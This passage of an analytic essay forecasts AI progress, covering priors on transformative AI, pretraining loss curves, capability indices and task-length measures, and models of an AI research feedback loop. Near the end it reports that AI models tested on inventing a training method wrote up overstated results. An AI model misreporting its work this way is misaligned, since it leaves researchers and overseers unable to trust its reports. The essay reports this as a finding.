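His solution was to replace the 50 percent with a more sensible first-year chance, 1/N, based on reference classes. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year becomes

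1 / (N + n)

One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another class was inventions that transform work and society, which are rarer. He settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model visually.

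If the chance of success starts at 1 in 300 in the first year of trying, the chance of success by 2036 falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. Measuring attempts by researchers' work instead of years raises it to 8 percent, and measuring them by compute raises it to 15 percent, because both were growing much faster than the number of years. Davidson's combined estimate was 8 percent, and other assumptions he considered plausible gave 1 to 18 percent.

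The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI is, so the progress of language models since 2021 has no effect on the result. Repeating the calendar-year version at the end of 2026 gives a 2.6 percent chance by 2036, lower than in 2021, because six more years have passed without success and fewer remain. Davidson intended his estimate as a starting point for people to adjust, and by now the adjustment should be large.

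His estimate of 8 percent and Laplace's 75 percent don't conflict, since one is about reaching a bar and the other is about continuing to move. To connect them, a forecaster needs to know how far away the bar is. Suppose effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, which adds 5.4 orders of magnitude in five years. Suppose also that AI has a 75 percent chance of avoiding a stall in that time, and that if it does stall, it gets half as far on average. If the bar is equally likely to be anywhere within the next 10 orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it in five years is

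0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.27 ≈ 0.47

or 47 percent. If the bar could be anywhere within the next 30, the chance is 16 percent. Raising the chance of avoiding a stall from 75 to 90 percent adds only about four percentage points in the first case and about one in the second, so uncertainty about the distance matters far more than uncertainty about a stall.

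## Whether measured AI progress is levelling off

As of early December 2026, none of the main measurements of language models shows progress levelling off. Several show it speeding up, and people disagree mostly about the cause. The measurements also differ on when progress sped up. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then dropped in 2026, while scores on capability tests began rising faster in 2024 and show no further change in pace in 2026.

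### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. The losses are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested every model on the same code, taken from its own codebase and held out of training, so the test can't get easier from one model to the next.

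A loss of L means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of e^(−L). The table converts the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into these probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
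| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

These small differences compound over a long text. A fall of 0.15, from 0.91 to 0.76, raises the probability that a model assigns to a given 100-token passage by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses:

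L(t) = L0 − 0.022 · (t − t0) before t0

L(t) = L0 − 0.156 · (t − t0) after t0

Here t is the date in years, t0 is a breakpoint in February 2026, and L0 is the loss at that point. The second line is about seven times as steep as the first, so the loss falls as much in nine months on the second line as in five years on the first.

The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the fit has four adjustable numbers (a level, two slopes and a date) and OpenAI published only 13 models, few of which came out after the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The basic pattern is more credible. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's base model was barely better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the loss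 then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. An unreleased OpenAI model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of the fit, has an even lower loss.

Part of the pattern could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 920 under the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token before would now have a loss of 0.91 × 1,000 / 920 = 0.99 without having become worse. An error like this would hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break, but it wouldn't explain why the loss fell so much afterward.

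The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov checked this with 19 open models, measuring loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and the results changed little whichever was used. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's own models might behave differently. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small.

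### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on a measure of overall capability.

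METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

We can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their values directly, because the companies tested their models on different data and some text is easier to predict. Code has strict grammar and is repetitive, so a mediocre model could have a lower loss on code than an excellent model has on essays. Different tokenizers also make the losses harder to compare.

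A shared test would solve most of this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a dataset for testing every company's models.

### Why the loss fell faster

Researchers may have started finding better methods and data faster, perhaps because AI systems were helping them. Or OpenAI may have fixed a problem that had held back its pretraining, and then released years of accumulated improvements at once. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts for 2027.

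gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues for the accumulated improvements. OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It is also widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining over the previous two years. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again in between, using computing power that its earlier problems had left idle. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

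If OpenAI released two years of saved-up progress over nine months, in addition to the progress it made during those months, it released 2.75 years of progress in 0.75 years. The underlying pace would then be 3.7 times slower than it looked, with the loss falling by about 0.043 a year instead of 0.156. The average since GPT-4 is almost the same, since the loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years.

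A rough calculation with the scaling law also suggests that the slow years need explaining more than the fast ones. OpenAI's older results for GPT-4, on a test of its own code, imply an exponent of 0.067 if the loss has no floor. With that exponent, the 12-fold annual growth in effective compute from the earlier examples would lower a loss of 0.91 by about 0.14 a year, close to the pace since February 2026. The slow years' pace of 0.022 a year would take only 1.4-fold growth. An exponent of 0.120 and a floor of 0.5 give similar results, with 12-fold growth lowering the loss by 0.11 a year and the slow pace taking 1.6-fold growth. So OpenAI's pretraining seems to have fallen far behind what its growing resources should have made possible, then caught up.

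OpenAI may have chosen some of that delay. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, has a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI was therefore able to train a better base model than the ones it mostly sold that year, but large models are expensive to run, and reinforcement learning was improving the smaller ones quickly.

Catching up is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling. According to 机器之心, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less. He thinks people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's training runs need. If the runs were that small, better methods and data probably explain much of the models' improvement, but the compute figures don't show whether people or AI systems found those methods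 and data.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. All the models would lie along one smooth curve if OpenAI had only increased its compute, but newer models would fall below the older models' curve if its methods had improved.

Outsiders would also need to know when researchers found each improvement. If most date from 2024 and 2025, gw is probably right. A surge of new discoveries after capable AI agents arrived would suggest that the agents helped, unless the number of researchers or the compute for experiments had also surged. The best evidence would be a record of similar research projects done with and without AI.

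The next few models will provide a simpler test. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the pace since February, almost a year and a half at the average pace since GPT-4, and nearly three years at the pace before 2026. Pachocki expects no return to the slow pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

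### Capability indices and task lengths

The broadest measure of finished models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

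Epoch AI links this acceleration to reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their ECI scores as 127 and 149. The best ECI score has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so the difference amounts to about 16 months of progress with almost no improvement in loss. OpenAI's flat loss curve before 2026 therefore reflected a plateau in pretraining, while capability kept rising.

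METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that an AI can complete. METR collected 228 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. It then fitted a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

where p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The AI's ability determines α, and β shows how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50 percent, which makes the left side zero and gives t = 2^(α/β).

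Suppose β is 0.7 and an AI has a horizon of one hour. Its chance of success is 80 percent on a 15-minute task and 20 percent on a four-hour task. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the AI can reliably do an hour's work. It also doesn't measure how long the AI takes, because it is based only on how long people take to do the tasks.

Time horizons have grown exponentially since GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. Epoch AI finds that this growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

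Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth between 2 and 30 minutes may therefore have made AI progress look more impressive than it was. But leading models now have horizons beyond 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

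The human times are also uncertain. METR typically had about four attempts at each task and averaged the successful ones. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much this matters. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

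The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

METR's latest results are in its fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR now has its own capability index, and neither it nor ECI shows a break in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling faster.

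### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a three-month assessment of progress inside Anthropic. It used Anthropic's own version of ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Many people concluded that AI agents were speeding up Anthropic's research.

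Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic let METR publish very little of the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the scores that METR did publish to see whether other trends fit them. In spring 2026 Anthropic added Mythos, a line of models larger than its Opus models. A larger model can raise the best score once without making later progress faster.

A one-time jump is hard to tell apart from a permanent doubling of the pace when there are only a few months of data and the error bars are large. If a company had been gaining 15 points a year, a jump of 7.5 points on top of its usual pace would bring its gain after six months to 15 points, the same as a doubled pace would. After a year and a half, the company would have gained 30 points with the jump and 45 with the doubled pace.

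METR argues that a jump alone can't explain the scores. dprkay agrees, but finds that a jump followed by a moderate acceleration fits quite well. In that fit, progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before Mythos, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to start helping Anthropic's researchers. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled, though all of this could be noise.

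Anthropic's researchers gave METR various explanations, 11 of which METR quoted. One researcher called hiring the biggest factor, and another listed it among the two biggest. A third favored an explanation unrelated to AI, but the published report blacks it out.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running series of LessWrong comments, suggests instead that OpenAI and Anthropic may have each sped up once for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The 2024 acceleration in ECI came entirely from OpenAI, which overtook its competitors, while Anthropic's scores showed no break until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace. If each new advance had sped up the whole industry, the frontier would now be moving at four times its original pace.

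This explanation needs only one cause, and it fits Kaplan's report that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but left pretraining loss almost unchanged. Because reinforcement learning had so little effect on that loss, it can't explain why both companies' losses fell faster in 2026. AI help with research could explain both changes, as could a combination of reinforcement learning, better pretraining and more staff.

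*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that if AI agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, they should have greatly helped OpenAI too, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good. OpenAI's researchers have used about ten times as many tokens since July, yet the number of experiments per researcher has barely grown. This is only modest evidence against a large effect, because agents could make each experiment more useful without increasing the number of experiments, especially if computing power limits how many a researcher can run.

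If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration is weak evidence about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. It still isn't evidence of a plateau, since both companies have so far kept their faster pace.

### Why the loss bends and the indices do not

A better base model should usually become a better finished model. If OpenAI's pretraining has been improving seven times as fast since February 2026, we would expect capability scores to have risen at least somewhat faster since then.

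On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, notice mistakes and try again. Improving this skill raises benchmark scores without lowering the base model's loss. Techkoll explains that the skill raises scores on both ECI and METR's index because both let models write as much as they need.

For example, suppose an index rises 17 points every year. Before 2026, better use of long outputs might supply 15 of those points and better base models 2. In 2026, the split might be 5 and 12. The index would keep rising at the same rate even though the loss curve bent sharply.

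This requires one source of progress to slow down just as another speeds up. That would be quite a coincidence if the two were unrelated, but they compete for the same researchers and computing power. dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of companies' training compute that its share may never double again. Once a company can no longer expand that stage quickly, it has more reason to work on pretraining. The straight trend in the index would then show one method taking over from another before progress stalls, as the compounding view predicts.

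METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its full reports. Another possibility is that some of the benefit of the lower loss has not yet appeared in the scores, because companies need time to learn how to train a new base model further.

If pretraining stalled again and stopped improving altogether, AI progress would slow by roughly half, assuming frontier models behave like the open ones that Ivanov studied. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. But Ivanov's models came out over just 18 months, when reinforcement learning was new and improving quickly. Without better base models, the gains from reinforcement learning might run out too.

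### Tests that run out of room

A benchmark can level off because models have solved nearly all of it, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, as Understanding AI points out. Progress measured by MMLU alone nearly stopped in the same years that ECI was rising faster.

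FrontierMath reached this point much faster. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Even a much better model could gain at most 2.4 points.

If ability rises at a constant rate and the score follows an S-curve, a score that goes from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months means that the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), rose by about 0.475 a month. At that rate, the score climbs from 26 to 86 percent in the middle six months, but only from 97.6 to 99.9 percent in the six months after September 2026. Ability improves by the same amount in both periods, but the second looks like a plateau on a chart.

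Saturated tests can hide a real plateau too. If every leading model scores 98 percent, the test can't show whether the newest one is any better. Researchers then write harder tests that concentrate on what current models get wrong, and developers train their next models to do better on them. Scores could keep rising on one new test after another even if models had stopped getting generally more capable.

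Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem, since an index can still distinguish models after they score near the maximum on some of its tests. But dprkay suspects that ECI may tend to produce straight lines because benchmark makers keep responding to new models, and developers to new benchmarks. If so, the index's trend could stay straight even if progress moderately slowed or accelerated.

Pretraining loss is a useful check on whether progress is levelling off because developers can keep the same test for years without models reaching a perfect score. But it can mislead. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Training for something other than predicting the next token could distort the measure in less obvious ways. Even an accurate loss has been a poor guide to which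 abilities would come next. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

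## Whether AI research automation can offset diminishing returns

AI agents may already explain part of the recent acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic. If agents take over most of the research, they could make up for slower growth in compute and for ideas that are getting harder to find. They could instead just use up the easy ideas sooner. The outcome depends largely on how much more research each successive improvement takes, which economists summarize in a single number.

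### A model of research effort

The standard model is

growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, or how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and a is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. If r is 2, a 1 percent rise in cumulative research effort eventually raises efficiency by 2 percent.

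Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate. Software can grow steadily too only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as S^β, which means

λ · (growth rate of R) = β · (growth rate of S)

so software grows r times as fast as effort. Chips show that r can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find. Their density doubled every two years while, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, the research effort behind them doubled roughly every ten, which makes r about 5.

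If effort stops growing, software still improves. With R constant, the solution is

S(t) = S(0) · (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start. S now grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. Suppose software has been tripling every year, r is 1.5 and λ is 1. After effort goes flat, software improves 2.3x in the first year, 1.3x in the fifth and 1.15x in the tenth. The total gain over five years is 10x, compared with 243x at the old pace. Flat effort therefore slows progress a great deal without stopping it.

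Automation changes what R depends on. Once AI systems do all the research, better software lets a company run more of them, or smarter ones, on the same chips. R then rises in step with S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = a · S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β) and fades if r is below 1. People call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, and it is the same loop as Erdil's software-only singularity.

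Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such systems. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish in a month and a half. At that rate, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only when the number of papers needed per doubling grows faster than the number of systems writing them.

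The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Eth and Davidson consider a month or two plausible because the computing power used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Software gain on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 13x after one year |
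| 0.7 | 1.35x | 46x after one year |
| 1 | 1x | 4,096x after one year |
| 1.4 | 0.82x | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63x | Infinite after 2.7 months |

Gains from a fixed number of chips must eventually stop, at which point r falls to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of human researchers. Even the cases where progress fizzles out are far from a plateau at first, since a 46x gain equals about three and a half years of progress at 3x a year.

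The number of chips will probably keep growing as well. If AI systems do all the research, r is below 1, and computing power grows at a steady rate c, the growth rate of software eventually settles at

c · r / (1 − r)

In the earlier example of a slowdown, compute growth fell from 4x to 1.4x a year, and software had to improve 8.6x a year to make up for it. By this formula, fully automated research could sustain that rate if r were about 0.86. With an r of 0.7, software improvement would settle at 2.2x a year, and AI would progress at about 45 percent of its old pace after the initial burst. Automation could therefore offset the slowdown in compute without causing an explosion, but only if r is in a fairly narrow range just below 1.

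### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best way to use limited resources | 1.1 |
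| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, but their estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the loop could either accelerate or slow down. The estimate for algorithms in general is especially rough because it compares a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

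They then adjust for what these estimates leave out. Techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities matter more to users than doing old tasks cheaply, which might double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed. These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range runs from the first row of the earlier table to a full explosion.

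Both numbers in the ratio are hard to measure. If software efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, r is 1.6, but if effort quadruples, r is 0.8. Counting computing power as part of effort would probably lower r, because AI companies' compute has grown faster than their research staff. Replacing 3x a year with Anson Ho's guess of 10x would roughly double r at any given growth in effort. Most of the estimates also track how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently it can run one.

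### Experiments need chips

A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers wouldn't have a thousand times as many chips on which to test their ideas. One way to include this is to treat research effort as a combination of labor, L, and computing power for experiments, K:

R = L^(1 − b) · K^b

If compute (K) is fixed and AI supplies the labor (L), L rises in proportion to S, but R rises only as S^(1 − b). The effective returns in the feedback loop then fall from r to (1 − b) · r. If labor and compute matter equally, b is one half, and an r of 1.4 is effectively 0.7.

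Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. K would effectively grow along with S, and the loop's r would return to its full value. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and work more on prompts and other techniques that need little compute.

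This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if they have to test ideas near the frontier, which moves as software improves. A near-frontier run that uses a tenth of a company's chips for a month will still use a tenth after the software improves, so the company can't do any more of these runs.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances need large runs. His team combined three improvements that help at any scale and measured a gain of 3.5x in a model with 165 million parameters, whereas he puts the gain from the Transformer at 10x to 50x at large scale. In 2019, researchers introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important only as models grew. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped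 pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. AI researchers restricted to small runs would therefore discard some of the best ideas and keep some bad ones.

Davidson disagrees, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs take place at the frontier. Josephson answers that the experiments companies call small have grown enormously and now use dozens or hundreds of high-end chips. If so, past progress relied on growth in these mid-sized experiments, and that growth would end if hardware were fixed.

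Past growth in compute may also have inflated the estimates of r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. In the example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1x as efficient at the scale where researchers discover it, and 4x as efficient after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Someone measuring progress after that growth would attribute the full 4x gain to research. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would hardly grow between the discovery and its use, so the gain would be only 1.1x, which is 7 percent of the 4x gain on a logarithmic scale.

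Davidson accepts that this lowers r, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In his example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it records a gain of about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5x. Scale couldn't inflate the result much because compute only tripled between the two measurements.

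I find this persuasive for a company's own recent figures, but it's less useful for the published estimates of r, which mostly come from public data covering many years. Even a small correction could matter when r is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5x is about three quarters of 3.3x, and the same discount would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 1.1. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

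Ho points out that a shortage of chips, which limits the size of training runs, may matter less if progress comes from better data, since AI systems might design better reinforcement learning tasks without larger runs. He still leans against an explosion in software progress, because people would probably have found large gains at a fixed scale already if they were easy to find. He gives about a 15 percent chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

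The largest training runs also take months, which limits how quickly research can produce better models. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A 30x gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave 10x for improving the model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head toward infinity at a particular date only if the time needed for each pass through the loop rapidly approaches zero. If every generation instead takes two months, and successive generations improve on the last by 2x, 3x, 4x and so on, the total improvement after a year is about 5,000x, which is faster than exponential growth but never becomes infinite.

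### Skepticism about the loop

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a loop that sustains itself, each improvement leads to another of equal size. On a simple reading of Naam's estimate, an improvement today leads to another that is only a tenth to a fifth as large. If it is a fifth, the rounds add up to

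1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25

and if it is a tenth, to 1.11. AI would then add 11 to 25 percent to the progress that comes from people and chips, with no runaway growth.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. If he is right about the last point, AI could do a larger share of the research every year while the pace of progress stayed the same. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, so he isn't predicting a plateau.

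His estimate is less informative about a future in which AI does all the research, because the loop should get stronger as people do less of the work. He also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that there had been an acceleration. Patel quotes its conclusion that AI use probably caused most of it, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

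Nathan Lambert raised a different objection in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), writing that AI research is messy. People look through the data, develop intuitions, and bet on large training runs because of a lingering feeling. While building the open model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily raising a score. AI agents, by contrast, mostly learn to improve narrow measures through rapid trial and error.

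Lambert also doubted that companies would give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. He said a falling share of compute for research, as companies used more of it to serve customers, would support his view. Dylan Patel has since seen companies shift compute toward research instead. Lambert also pointed to AI's failure to make discoveries despite all it had memorized, but the mathematical results of 2026 have largely undermined that argument. His point about intuition is harder to test because nobody records the experiments that researchers rightly decide not to run.

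### What AI contributes to research now

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimates for March and October were:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
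| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate, the agents will complete about 70 percent of the shorter tasks and two thirds of the longer ones by May 2027. But success depends heavily on the task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

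Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research in which AI takes the lead, using a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it does the task without human involvement. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

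To get this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own. Claude may overrate its own contribution, though a constant bias couldn't easily produce such a large rise in six months.

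Neither company's figure is a measure of faster progress. A formula known as Amdahl's law shows why the difference can be large. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would be at most 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent at most 100 times. Most of the speedup comes near the end of automation, so modest effects today are not a good reason to dismiss the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. These estimates understate the speedup if researchers can skip slow tasks or replace them with faster ones.

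The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company expects AI to keep making research more efficient while people choose its direction, and it considers a stall unlikely. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But the company also had more compute by then, so the increase may not be due to agents. Other bottlenecks may stay hidden until the current ones are gone, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

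### Many small ideas and one large one

The agents do best on tasks with a quick, clear measure of success, such as speeding up a training run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which is a harder task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been exposed to the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether AI can invent one.

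This is only one method, and a randomly chosen human researcher probably wouldn't have invented it either. Still, it differs from the small gains that agents have found in the NanoGPT speedrun and similar contests. The overstated write-ups are also a problem, because if a company ran thousands of these projects at once, people or other AI systems would have to check the results, which would use up some of the time and compute that automation saved.

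Lambert expects the gap to last. He writes that raising a score makes a model a bit better, but doesn't involve the kind of thinking that led someone to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning for o1. O'Neill said much the same about the first GPT models. AI systems now prove famous results in mathematics, but Patel quotes Toby Ord as seeing "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He expects AI research, which he thinks requires little new theory, to need it even less.

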